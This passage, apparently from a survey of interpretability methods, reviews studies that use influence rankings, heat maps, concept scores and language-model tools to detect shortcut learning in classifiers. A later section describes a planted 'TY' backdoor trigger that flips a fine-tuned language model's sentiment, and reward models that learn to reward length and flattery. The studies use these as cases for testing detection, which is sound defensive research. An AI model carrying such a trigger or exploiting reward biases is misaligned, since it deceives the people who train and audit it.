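Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, compared the estimates with the results of retraining. On a tiny network, where they could compute *H* exactly, the rank correlation between the two was 0.97 with weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) and 0.51 without it. They then trained larger networks with weight decay. For each of two test images, they checked whether retraining gave the same ranking of the 40 training images with the highest estimated influence.

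| Network | MNIST, test image with the highest loss | MNIST, test image with median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network (2,600 parameters) | 0.87 | 0.82 | not tested | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

The estimates were mostly worse for the image with median loss. This is a problem for discovering shortcuts, because a model with a shortcut classifies ordinary test images correctly, so an auditor who has only those images will be examining inputs with low loss.

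On ImageNet the correlations were below 0.15, but the retraining was also unreliable. When Basu and colleagues trained the same network for longer on all the images, the loss on one test image fell by 0.68, which could easily hide the effect of deleting one of the 1.2 million images. They suggest measuring the influence of groups of images instead, which would also be better suited to detecting shortcuts.

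In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) offer a more favourable reading. They split the mismatch between the formula and retraining into five parts and found that calculation errors were small for most networks. Most of the mismatch arose because the formula and retraining describe different experiments. Retraining starts from fresh random parameters, while the formula starts from the trained network. Practical versions of the formula also include a damping term that keeps the parameters close to their trained values. And because most networks stop training early, retraining mixes the effect of the deletion with the effect of further training.

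According to Bae and colleagues, the formula does closely approximate how the trained network would change if it fitted one example less closely while its parameters and other predictions stayed about the same. That seems closer to what an auditor wants to know, because an audit concerns one particular network, not the ones that retraining might have produced.

*Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) still described the reason for the fragility as unclear. But *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) and *Steering by Influence* (2026) both adopt the interpretation, and replace *H* with a related matrix that never has negative curvature. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, notes that the original form performs poorly in practice.

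### Three cues, planted in one class

Adebayo and colleagues used three collections of images. The first includes 12,282 training X-rays of the hands of children and adolescents, which the model sorts into five stages of development. The second includes 5,778 training X-rays of knees, each labelled with one of five grades of arthritis. The third contains photographs of ten breeds of dog.

The researchers added one of three cues to a single class in each dataset: a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, the cue appeared in images of children who had not reached puberty. They trained a small network and a ResNet-50, repeating the training five times from different random starting points.

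They checked whether each model trained on tagged images relied on the tag, using their spurious score, which measures how often adding the cue moves an image into the marked class. A model with a score above 0.85 counted as a shortcut model, while a normal model had to score below 0.1 for all three cues and every class. These thresholds give the audit a known right answer, but they exclude models with scores in between, where natural shortcuts often lie. For example, the COVID-19 network that gave an X-ray a probability of about one half after a marker swap would be hard to place in either group.

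With both kinds of model in hand, the researchers defined three measures, each a comparison between two explanations.

| Measure | Explanation | Compared with | What high similarity means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known cue | Shortcut model, image with the cue | An ideal explanation that marks only the cue | The method can confirm a suspicion |
| Unknown cue | Shortcut model, image without the cue | Normal model, image without the cue | Nothing warns the auditor |
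| False alarm | Normal model, image with the cue | Shortcut model, image with the cue | The method may implicate a cue that the model doesn't use |

### Heat maps mark the tag either way

Adebayo and colleagues compared heat maps using the structural similarity index, which measures how alike two pictures look. They treated values from 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the range of values across four heat-map methods for the hospital tag. Its last column uses a variant of the false-alarm measure that compares the normal model's map with the ideal map of the tag.

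| Images | Known cue | Unknown cue | False alarm | Normal model against the ideal map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | 0.65–0.81 | 0.35–0.75 | 0.51–0.68 | 0.46–0.61 |
| Knees | 0.47–0.76 | 0.32–0.66 | 0.45–0.69 | 0.41–0.63 |
| Dogs | 0.71–0.88 | 0.39–0.64 | 0.59–0.73 | 0.73–0.81 |

The maps of a shortcut model mark the tag, as the known-cue column shows, but so do the maps of a normal model. On the dog photographs, the simplest method (the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel) matched the ideal map at 0.71 for the shortcut model and 0.76 for the normal one. An auditor who saw the tag highlighted would therefore have learned almost nothing about whether the model used it.

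Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, confirmed this with a stronger design. They put a translucent watermark on 80% of the dog images and 20% of the cat images in one training set, on half of each in another, and on none in a third. The watermark helps predict the animal only in the first set. Models trained on that set relied on the watermark, since their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on test images where the watermark no longer went with the animal. Yet five heat-map methods highlighted the watermark for all three kinds of model. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance the maps gave that area, while whether the watermark had predicted the class in training explained at most 3%. The maps resembled the output of an edge-detection filter, which uses no model.

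Blur was even harder to detect. In the hand X-rays, the known-cue values fell to between 0.13 and 0.21, so even an auditor who suspected blur could not have confirmed it from a map.

The unknown-cue results are less clear than Adebayo and colleagues suggest. They conclude that heat maps of images without the cue give no warning. But for the tag, three of the four methods scored between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak similarity on the paper's scale. The two models' maps therefore looked rather different even when no tag was present. This may mean little, because maps from two normal models with different starting points might differ just as much. Without that comparison, the low scores neither support nor refute the conclusion.

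### Concept scores need the right concept

A concept score measures how strongly a model's output for a class depends on a concept that a person has chosen. Adebayo and colleagues computed these scores with a method called TCAV. For each concept, such as the wrist or a particular row of finger joints, they collected 325 images that a radiologist had annotated. They trained a linear classifier to separate the network's internal representations of these images from those of other images. This gives a direction for the concept, and they measured how much the class output changes along that direction.

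When the researchers added the tag or the stripes to the list of concepts, the scores revealed the shortcut. The scores did not reveal the blur. When the list contained only anatomy, a statistical test found no significant difference between the shortcut model's scores and the normal model's. The test could have missed a difference, but the result fits how the method works, because there is no obvious reason for the wrist score to change when a model learns to rely on a tag.

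Adebayo and colleagues also conclude that concept scores are less prone to false alarms than heat maps. But their published results show no significant difference between the two kinds of model in the false-alarm test, and by their definition, similar explanations should mean more false alarms.

An auditor who responds by testing a very long list of concepts may get unreliable scores. *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty Aware* (2023) reports a test with a letter tag planted on pictures of cars and planes. Concept scores recovered the tag's importance when the tag was on the list, but adding irrelevant concepts, in this case animals, made the scores unreliable. Software can also propose the concepts by cutting images into segments, but when Adebayo and colleagues tried this, the segmentation isolated the hospital tag in only 25% of the images they tested and did not help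 with stripes or blur.

### What the influence rankings retrieved

Because of the problems that Basu and colleagues had reported, Adebayo and colleagues computed the rankings by applying the formula to a logistic regression that imitated the deep network. They collected the network's internal representations of each training image, compressed them to 1,000 numbers and trained the regression on these to reproduce the network's output. The two models' outputs had a correlation of 0.87. Logistic regression has the convex loss that the formula needs, but the rankings then explain the regression instead of the network, and they could miss a cue that the network uses if the regression did not reproduce it.

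For test images that contained the cue, more of the top-ranked training images also contained it when the model was a shortcut model than when it wasn't. This held for all three cues, including blur, which the heat maps and concept scores had failed to reveal. A person would still have to notice that the top-ranked images share a blurred background, which is much less conspicuous than a tag.

However, the comparison with the normal model may be too easy to pass. If the normal models were trained on clean images, they had no tagged images to retrieve, so the share was bound to rise. A better control is a model trained on just as many tagged images, but with the tag unrelated to the class, like the networks that Clark and colleagues trained with watermarks on half of each class.

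Adebayo and colleagues scored the rankings with a version of the class test from Hanawa and colleagues, which measures the fraction of top-ranked training images that belong to the test image's true class. This fraction rose when a model relied on a shortcut. With a planted tag, this happens because every tagged training image belongs to the same class. A model that groups images by their tags therefore retrieves ten tagged hands of children before puberty, all with the right label. Adebayo and colleagues warn that the measure can give "illusory confidence" in a defective model.

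The same weakness affects their result for unknown cues. On images without the cue, the class fractions of the shortcut model and the normal model did not differ significantly, and they count this as a failure of the rankings. But the fraction depends only on labels, so ten tagged hands and ten untagged hands of the same age get the same value, although an auditor could tell them apart at once. The measure therefore can't show whether the rankings would have revealed the shortcut to an auditor.

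Adebayo and colleagues advise starting from a test image that has the suspected cue, but this advice rests more on reasoning than on this measurement. It agrees with the two-number example, where the neighbours of an untagged patient were ordinary untagged X-rays. That pattern does not always hold. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) reports a case in which training images with a planted patch ranked highest for a test image without one.

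### Two hundred people and a dog classifier

The measures compare explanations with each other, so Adebayo and colleagues also asked people to use the explanations. Two hundred participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave their reasons. The researchers told one randomly chosen group that the model might rely on spurious cues and did not tell the other, blinded group. Participants saw a heat map, concept scores, influential training images or, as a control, only the model's predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

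| Explanation | Blinded, normal model | Blinded, shortcut model | Informed, normal model | Informed, shortcut model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

No blinded group rejected the shortcut model. Among the informed groups, only the users of concept scores rejected it, with a median of 2. They probably had the easiest task, because each concept score is labeled with the concept's name, so someone who has heard about tags can look for "tag" in the chart.

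The influential training images got a median score of 3 in every condition, whether or not participants had been told about possible cues. Blinded participants who saw the images trusted the shortcut model less than the control group did, a difference Adebayo and colleagues mark as statistically significant. But they also trusted the normal model less, by the same amount. The images seem to have made people more doubtful in general without helping them tell a good model from a bad one.

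Blinded users of heat maps and concept scores, however, rated the shortcut model one point below the normal one. This lower rating counts for something, though it falls short of rejection. But one point is a coarse measure. Informed participants who saw only predictions rated the shortcut model one point *above* the normal one, which can hardly reflect better knowledge of the model.

### How far the conclusion reaches

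Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations they tested is effective when the cue is unknown. For exemplars, the evidence is mainly the 3s in the table, because the class measure is inconclusive. There are several reasons not to extend the result to every audit that uses examples.

One limitation is the participants' lack of expertise. Of the 200 participants, 99 reported little or no familiarity with machine learning. The participants were also not experts on the subject of the pictures. That may matter little for a tag on a photograph of a beagle, which anyone can see is out of place. It matters a great deal in medicine, where the hip view looked suspicious only to someone who knew when the hospital takes it. The study did not test radiologists on X-rays.

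The question was also difficult. To decide whether to recommend a model, participants had to notice the cue, suspect that the model used it and consider this serious enough to lower their rating. In the bird experiments, laypeople only had to decide whether a highlighted patch lay on the bird, and they rarely disagreed. Some of the failure in the dog study may come from asking people to rate the model when they could have usefully reported what they saw.

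Finally, the test used a single ranking method to represent all exemplar-based explanations. Adebayo and colleagues compared it with two other ways of ranking training examples on 150 test images and found average rank correlations of 0.88 and 0.76. The choice of ranking method therefore probably made little difference overall, though two rankings of thousands of images can agree closely and still differ in the top five, which are all that a person sees. Neither the test nor this comparison covered part-prototypes or top-activating images. Those don't depend on a test image, so the objection that an auditor must already have an image with the cue doesn't apply to them. The prototypes of a network trained on tagged hands might show the tag to someone who had never thought of it.

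### A classifier in the auditor's place

People may fail to find a shortcut because the explanation contains no trace of it or because they can't see the trace. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) tried to separate these possibilities by replacing the person with a trained classifier. The classifier predicts from an explanation whether the explained model relies on a shortcut, and its accuracy is the score. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and suggests that the explanation carries no usable information. Unlike the measures of Adebayo and colleagues, the score has the same meaning for heat maps, concepts and training examples.

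Cardozo and colleagues also found a fault in the older measures by testing them on artificial explanations. On the known-cue measure, a perfect heat map scored 1.000 and random noise scored 0.965, compared with 0.82 and 0.51 on their own measure. The fault may be less severe on photographs and X-rays, since Adebayo and colleagues found that two random images score close to zero, but it makes the absolute scores hard to trust.

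The main experiment used two collections of computer-generated shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes, with a small square, a stripe or whole-image noise as the planted cue. For each cue, the researchers trained 100 shortcut models and 100 normal ones. The classifier learned from the explanations of 70 models of each kind and was tested on the other 60, so it couldn't rely on the quirks of individual models. This addresses the doubt about the low heat-map similarities in the earlier study. To find influential examples, Cardozo and colleagues used a method that uses gradients from several points in training and doesn't need a Hessian.

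The most interesting scores are those for images without the cue, where an auditor would have to begin. The ranges cover the three cues.

| Explanation | dSprites, class that had the cue | dSprites, other classes | 3dshapes, class that had the cue | 3dshapes, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 0.84–0.90 | 0.59–0.69 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Influential examples | 0.88–0.94 | 0.71–0.86 | 0.82–0.92 | 0.62–0.84 |
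| Concepts | 0.62–0.65 | 0.58–0.65 | 0.53–0.65 | 0.56–0.64 |

All of these are above 0.5. The influential examples did best on dSprites, and the heat maps were almost perfect on 3dshapes, even for images that had no cue and belonged to a class that never had one. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those maps that would alert a person to the shortcut. They conclude that explanations often contain much information about shortcuts in a form that people can't perceive.

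This answers part of Adebayo and colleagues' argument, but it doesn't show that anyone could find an unknown shortcut this way. The classifier was trained on explanations from 140 models whose status the researchers already knew, all with the same cue that the classifier later had to detect. The engineer with the knee X-rays has only one model and wouldn't know which cue to plant when training the other 139. A fairer test of discovery would be to train the classifier on squares and stripes and then try it on noise.

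The high scores for influential examples may also come from differences in the training data. Cardozo and colleagues describe one dataset with the cue and one without it. If each model's influential examples came from its own training set, the classifier could recognise the shortcut models by the squares in the retrieved pictures, whether or not the models used them. But a person could see the squares too, so the examples might be more useful to an auditor than the heat maps, whose traces were invisible.

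Later work has developed heat maps further than example-based explanations. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Puyol-Antón and colleagues, 2025) also replaces a person's inspection of individual maps with a comparison over a whole dataset. It divides every image into regions, ranks the regions by importance and combines the rankings into a profile of the model. It then compares the audited model's profile with those of a model trained on balanced data and a model trained to predict the suspected attribute, such as a patient's sex. The auditor has to name the attribute but doesn't have to identify the pixels that reveal it.

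An auditor could do something similar with influence rankings by computing them for many test images, counting which training images come up most often and looking at those first. Rajani and colleagues counted neighbours this way for their sentence pairs, but only to choose which examples to delete.

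## Word overlap in sentence pairs and a red patch on sheep: combining training examples with heat maps

In the blinded study, people who saw influential training images could not tell a model with a shortcut from a normal one. One likely reason is that an influence ranking gives each training image a single score, which doesn't show which part of the image mattered. Heat maps mark parts of the test input, but they don't show where in the training data the model learned to use those parts, and they can't mark a cue that the test input lacks. Several researchers have therefore combined the two methods by drawing a heat map on the training example. They started with text, where one shortcut was already well documented.

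### A rule that is right 89% of the time

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models for natural language inference predict that a premise implies a hypothesis whenever all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise. This rule correctly predicts that "The lawyer was advised by the actor" implies "The actor advised the lawyer". But it also predicts that "The doctors visited the lawyer" implies "The lawyer visited the doctors", which is wrong.

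MNLI, a training set of about 393,000 sentence pairs from ten genres, has 2,158 pairs with complete word overlap in which the premise implies the hypothesis, and 261 in which it doesn't. The rule that complete overlap means the premise implies the hypothesis is therefore right for 89% of these pairs. About half of the exceptions have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis. A model can handle those by adding a second crude rule about negation and keeping the first.

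To test whether models use the rule, McCoy and colleagues built HANS, a diagnostic set of 30,000 pairs made from 30 sentence templates. Every hypothesis consists of words from its premise, but only half of the hypotheses follow from their premises. Four models trained on MNLI got nearly all of that half right. On the other half, their accuracy was mostly below 10%, where guessing would give 50%. One of the four, the widely used language model BERT, got every pair wrong when only the subject and object had been swapped. Crowd workers averaged just 76% on HANS, but they did about equally well on both halves.

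### Do the most influential pairs share their words?

HANS shows how a model behaves on a whole group of sentence pairs. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020) wanted to know whether word overlap contributed to a single prediction. They reasoned that if it did, the training pairs with the most influence on that prediction should also have high overlap.

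They trained BERT on 10,000 MNLI pairs and ranked these pairs by their influence on the model's predictions for 30 HANS pairs, one from each template. Because influence estimates can be unreliable in deep networks, they first tested the estimates by retraining. Removing the 10% of training pairs that most supported a prediction lowered the model's confidence in it by about 12% on average, while removing a random 10% made almost no difference.

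For one HANS pair about a manager and a secretary, the most supportive training pairs each had two sentences that shared most of their words, though none of the pairs were about offices. In one of them, the premise and the hypothesis were both "Because you're having fun."

To measure this pattern, Han and colleagues fitted a curve to all the training pairs:

overlap ≈ *a* + *b* · influence + *c* · influence²

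The squared term captures pairs at both ends of the ranking, which strongly support or strongly oppose the prediction. A positive *c* means that overlap is higher at these ends than in the middle. Influence is measured in standard deviations, so if overlap runs from 0 to 1, a *c* of 0.0033 adds 0.33 to the expected overlap of a pair ten standard deviations from the average.

| Test pairs | *c* for word overlap (× 10⁻³) | *c* for negation (× 10⁻³) |
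|---|---|---|
| HANS, model answered yes | 3.28 | not reported |
| HANS, model answered no | 3.30 | not reported |
| 50 ordinary MNLI pairs | 0.65 | not reported |
| HANS pairs where the right answer is yes | 3.05 | −1.13 |
| The same pairs with "not" added to the hypothesis | 0.53 | 0.27 |

Han and colleagues conclude from the third row that the model relies less on overlap in ordinary text. That may be true, but ordinary pairs also have less overlap, which could also explain why high-overlap training pairs have less influence on them. The last two rows are better evidence because adding "not" sharply reduces the influence of high-overlap pairs, even though most of the shared words remain.

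The first two rows show a limit of the method, because the coefficient is practically the same whether the model gave the answer that the shortcut predicts or the opposite one. The coefficient therefore seems to measure whether the model detects the overlap, which doesn't establish that the overlap decides the answer. Han and colleagues call a cue's presence in the influential examples "necessary" but not "sufficient" for concluding that the model exploited it. They also had to name the cue before they could compute its coefficient, so the analysis could only confirm a shortcut they already suspected.

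### Marking the words in the training example

An auditor who doesn't know the cue has to read the influential examples and guess. Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, tried to make the guessing easier with what they call training-feature attribution. It works in two steps:

1. Rank the training examples for one test input, either by influence or by closeness in the model's internal representation.
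2. For each top example, calculate how much its score would change if each of its words changed slightly, and highlight the words with the largest effect.

The result is a heat map on the training example. For single-word cues, a program can also count which words the heat maps highlight most often across many examples.

One test used IMDB film reviews, some of which include a rating such as "8/10". A model meant to judge the writer's opinion from the prose can use the rating as a shortcut. When Pezeshkpour and colleagues replaced the ratings in 100 test reviews with ones that contradicted the review, 38% of the predictions flipped. They then checked how often each method ranked a number from 1 to 10 among the five most important words.

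For HANS, they took 1,000 pairs with word overlap and checked whether the word marked most strongly in the retrieved training pair occurred in both of that pair's sentences. The table shows both results. "Gradients" and "integrated gradients" are two standard ways of drawing heat maps.

| Ranking of training examples | Marking of words | IMDB: rating among the top five words | HANS: top word in both sentences |
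|---|---|---|---|
| None (heat map on the test input) | Integrated gradients | 78% | not applicable |
| Influence | None | 0% | 32.0% |
| Influence | Gradients | 98% | 37.9% |
| Influence | Integrated gradients | 78% | 39.5% |
| Closeness | Gradients | 84% | 71.6% |
| Closeness | Integrated gradients | 53% | 80.9% |

Marking was decisive for the influence ranking on the ratings, but it added less than eight percentage points for word overlap, where switching from influence to closeness made a much larger difference. Part of the 80.9% may reflect high overlap in the closest training pairs, because almost any marked word would then occur in both sentences. The published results don't include a score for closeness without marking, which would settle this.

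Word overlap is hard to detect with a heat map because it is a relation between two sentences, and the map can only mark individual words. In a HANS pair, every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, so the map can't help show whether the model relies on overlap. A training pair usually contains some words that aren't shared, so a map that marks only the shared ones is a clue, but a person still has to notice the pattern and infer the rule. Pezeshkpour and colleagues call such cues abstract, and for these they provide marked examples for people to inspect instead of an automatic count.

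The method also found previously unreported cues. In a model that detects hate speech in tweets, the marked words included "@", "!", "you" and "white". Hiding "!" changed 7.6% of the predictions for tweets that contained it, and hiding "white" changed 33.3%, compared with 1.8% for a random word. The punctuation marks look like shortcuts. It is less clear whether "white" is one, because "trash" was also on the list and the two words together form an insult.

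All of these tests started from test inputs that exposed the problem, such as reviews with ratings or tweets that the model had misclassified. Pezeshkpour and colleagues say building a set of such inputs is the biggest challenge for their approach.

### Nine students look for planted words

Pezeshkpour and colleagues also tested whether the marks help people. They planted cues in the IMDB reviews, for example by inserting adjectives such as "cinematic" into positive reviews only. Nine graduate students in language processing or machine learning each did three tasks, each with a different kind of cue and a different explanation. In each task they saw ten reviews, looked for the planted words and could type in their own text to see how the model responded.

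Their average accuracy was 3.7% with the influential training reviews alone, 31.6% with a heat map on the test review, and 47.0% with a heat map on the influential training reviews. Nine people would average 3.7% if one found a third of the words and the others found none. Most of those who had only the unmarked training reviews gave up early.

These conditions were much easier than those of the blinded study, because the students knew they were looking for words linked to the label, started from mistakes, and could run their own intervention tests. They still got almost nothing from unmarked training examples, which supports the idea that the missing marks are a large part of the problem, at least for texts that take minutes to read. The gap between 31.6% and 47.0% is much less certain, since the study had nine people.

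### A red square that the test image did not contain

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* applies the same idea to photographs. The researchers added a red square to the bottom right corner of the sheep pictures in a training set, then trained a network to tell sheep from cows. The test pictures had no squares, and the network often mistook the sheep in them for cows.

For one of these mistakes, they drew an ordinary heat map on the test picture. It mostly marked the sheep, which didn't help, because the error was caused by a missing red square. They then ranked the training pictures. The top one showed a sheep with a red square, and its heat map was strongest on the square.

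They ranked the pictures by gradient cosine, the measure that scored highest in Hanawa and colleagues' class test. It compares the directions in which a training example and the test example, given its correct label, would push the model's parameters. The heat map shows how much changing each pixel of the training picture would change this similarity. When they ranked the pictures by plain influence functions instead, the top ones were often outliers.

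### Why nearest neighbours would have missed it

A nearest-neighbour search would probably have failed on this sheep, because its neighbours are likely to be cows without squares. In the worked example, the neighbours of the diseased, untagged patient were similarly ordinary healthy X-rays.

Gradient cosine avoids this because it takes the label into account. In a network's last layer, an example's push is its embedding (with a 1 added for the constant term) multiplied by the model's error on that example. With two classes, the error has one sign for diseased patients and the opposite sign for healthy ones. We can calculate both measures for the untagged patient:

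| Training images | Straight-line distance | Gradient cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased, tagged | 3 | 0.43 |
| Healthy, untagged | 1 | −0.71 |

Ranking by gradient cosine puts the tagged images first, ahead of the healthy images that come first by distance. It does this because it favours images with the patient's correct label, all of which have tags in this training set, and not because it has detected that a tag is missing. An auditor who knows the correct class could get the same result by searching for the nearest neighbours within it.

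The heat map then highlights the right part of the image for her. In the worked example, the gradient cosine is twice as sensitive to the tag as to the disease, and in the opposite direction, so a fainter tag would make the training image more similar to the test image. The map marks the tag because the two images differ there, which is what someone looking for a missing cue needs to know.

This depends on nearly every training image of the class containing the cue. If only half of the sheep had red squares, the sheep most similar to an unmarked one would probably be unmarked too, and the square might not appear among the top examples.

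The evidence for the missing cue is one published picture, with no measure of how often the method works. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* also reports a larger test, which used a training set of dogs, ships and cars and varied the share of dog pictures with a patch from 0% to 100%. The more dogs had the patch, the more the heat maps on the training pictures concentrated on it. But the test pictures were ships that also had the patch, so an ordinary heat map might have revealed it too. The paper does not test whether people can find a shortcut with these maps.

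### UNMASK: a language model proposes, edits decide

Even with marked examples, somebody has to work out what they have in common. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, give this job to a large language model. Their system has four steps:

1. A language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a short program that returns true or false for any example.
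2. The system runs these programs on the training data and keeps the patterns that go with a label in two separate parts of it.
3. It checks whether the classifier gives that label too often when the pattern is present but the label is wrong.
4. A language model rewrites examples so that the pattern disappears and the meaning stays the same, and a second language model checks the result. If the classifier's probability for the label drops significantly, the pattern counts as a shortcut.

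Writing patterns as programs solves the problem with abstract cues, because a program can count the words two sentences share. On MNLI, the system selected ten patterns, including three versions of word overlap and several kinds of negation. The edits confirmed nine of them for BERT and six for RoBERTa, a similar model with more extensive pretraining. One pattern, "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, had one of the strongest links to a label but failed the test on both models. A person who saw it in a row of training examples would probably have taken it for a shortcut.

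The rediscovery of overlap and negation is weaker evidence that the system can find unknown cues than it seems, because the language model was probably trained on papers that describe both. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge two other limits. The system can only find cues that a short program can express, so it would miss one such as a writer's style. When several patterns occur together, the edits remove them all at once, so the measured effect may be too large for any one of them.

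UNMASK's first two steps don't involve the classifier, so it isn't an exemplar-based explanation in the usual sense. It gives a language model a sample of the training data, whereas an influence ranking selects the examples that mattered to one prediction. The two methods could be combined by giving the language model the influential examples.

### Tracing shortcuts in large language models

Researchers have also begun to use training examples to find shortcuts in large language models. They mostly look in the data for fine-tuning, the later stage of training that adapts a model to a task. The clearest case is reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during its training. A reward model learns from pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. If people tend to prefer longer answers, it may learn to reward length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) lists other cues that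 reward models rely on, including flattery, the position of an answer and redundant whitespace.

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, planted a preference for longer answers by switching the labels of 6.6% of 15,000 answer pairs. They trained a reward model on all the pairs and ranked them by how much they harmed the model's performance on a separate set in which the better answer was short. The ranking separated the switched pairs from the rest with an AUC of 0.8, compared with about 0.6 for nearest neighbours and similar methods. For a planted preference for flattery, the AUC was 0.71.

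They then applied the method to the original data. People who checked the 100 most harmful pairs judged 47 to be wrongly labelled, compared with 13 in a random sample of 100, so the method also finds problems that nobody planted. But the auditor has to suspect length to build a set of good short answers, so the method is again confirming a shortcut the auditor already suspects. Fifty such answers were enough, but they had to resemble the training data. The AUC fell to 0.62 when the set came from a different source.

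Highlighting single words works in these models too. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) planted a trigger, the letters "TY" at the start of the prompt, in 5% of the fine-tuning examples, so that the model learned to change the sentiment of its answer whenever the trigger appeared. For prompts with the trigger, older gradient-based methods placed at most about 10 planted examples among the 100 top-ranked training examples, when chance would give 5. Their own method, which compares internal representations together with their gradients, placed nearly 100 there. In another experiment, they taught a model that the chemical symbol for silver is "Na". For one wrong answer, their method retrieved the responsible training examples and highlighted "Na" in them. Planted examples closely resemble one another, so natural shortcuts will probably be harder to trace.

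An auditor may see very different examples depending on the ranking method. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 ranking methods on 35 fine-tuned language models with up to 8 billion parameters. Rankings based on gradients had almost no correlation with those based on the similarity of text embeddings. They warn that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim. An auditor who finds nothing suspicious in one list of examples therefore has good reason to look at a list from a different kind of method.

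## Bird feeders and hummingbirds in ImageNet: screening a thousand classes with top-activating images

Unlike an influence ranking, top-activating images don't depend on a test input. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) used them to look for natural shortcuts in all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They found that many training photographs of hummingbirds show the bird at a feeder, and that several classifiers label a photograph of a feeder "hummingbird" even when there is no bird in it.

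### When a shortcut is harmful

A network can use a cue without being badly misled by it. A feeder might slightly raise the score for "hummingbird", which helps when the bird is blurred. People use context in much the same way. Neuhaus and colleagues therefore looked only for what they call harmful spurious features, shortcuts strong enough to make the classifier predict a class when the object is absent.

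They distinguish two ways this can happen. In a "spurious class extension", the classifier assigns a class to pictures that don't belong to it, such as "hummingbird" to a feeder without a bird. Test accuracy may not reveal this, because ImageNet has no class for bird feeders and its test set is therefore unlikely to include pictures of feeders alone. In a "spurious shared feature", the same cue appears in two classes. Water jets appear in photographs of both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats, so the classifier labels many fountains "fireboat". The same cue can cause both problems. The classifiers also labelled photographs of bees on a feeder "hummingbird", although "bee" is an ImageNet class. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), which reuses Neuhaus and colleagues' images, reports that most of the shortcuts they found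 are class extensions.

### Splitting a class score into components

The network that Neuhaus and colleagues examined has 2,048 neurons in the last layer before the answer. These have to serve 1,000 classes, so a single neuron may respond to quite different things in different classes. The researchers instead looked for combinations of neurons that vary together within one class. They call the method class-wise neural PCA, after principal component analysis, a standard way to find the directions in which data vary most. For a class *k*, it works as follows:

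1. Take the 2,048 neuron values φ(*x*) for an image and multiply each by the weight that class *k* gives to that neuron. This produces a list ψ(*x*) = *w* ⊙ φ(*x*), in which each entry is one neuron's contribution to the class score. The entries add up to the score, apart from a constant.
2. Average these lists over the training images of the class and subtract the average ψ̄ from each list. Then compute the covariance matrix, which records how the entries vary together.
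3. Find the eigenvectors *v*₁, *v*₂, … of this matrix. They are perpendicular directions of length 1, ordered by how much the training images vary along them.
4. Calculate how much each direction contributes to the score of an image. For direction *l*, the contribution is α*ₗ*(*x*) = (sum of the entries of *vₗ*) × (*vₗ* · (ψ(*x*) − ψ̄)).

The class score is then the sum of all these contributions plus a constant that is the same for every image.

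Suppose there are only two neurons, and for one photograph the first neuron's weighted value is 3 above the class average and the second's is 1 below it. The score is therefore 2 above average. If the first eigenvector is (0.6, 0.8), the photograph's position along it is 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = 1. The eigenvector's entries add up to 1.4, so the first component contributes 1 × 1.4 = 1.4. The second eigenvector is (−0.8, 0.6). The photograph's position along it is −3 and its entries add up to −0.2, so the second component contributes −3 × −0.2 = 0.6. The two contributions add up to the difference of 2.

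A component is useful to an auditor if it picks out training photographs with something in common. The second component for "hummingbird" picks out feeders. Neuhaus and colleagues found a feeder in 15% of the class's training images and part of a feeder in another 15%, which the third component picked out.

### What the labeller saw

If the five top-activating photographs of a component all show a hummingbird at a feeder, we can't tell from them whether the component responds to the bird or the feeder. Neuhaus and colleagues therefore added a synthesised image, made by a program that starts from uniform grey and changes the pixels, within a fixed limit, to raise the component's contribution as much as it can. Because the starting picture is blank, whatever appears comes from the network. If a feeder appears without a bird and the network confidently labels the result "hummingbird", the shortcut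 is probably harmful.

This requires an adversarially robust network, one trained to resist small, deliberate pixel changes that would flip an ordinary network's answer. With an ordinary network, the procedure produces meaningless noise, so the researchers screened a robust version of ResNet-50, a standard image network.

For each class, they synthesised images for the 128 components with the largest variance and kept the ten components whose images the network assigned to the class most confidently. For each of these ten components, a labeller saw the synthesised image, the five top-activating training photographs and a heat map for each of these pictures. The labeller marked the component as a shortcut if the synthesised image mainly showed something other than the class object, the five photographs consistently showed the same thing, and the heat maps lay mostly off the object.

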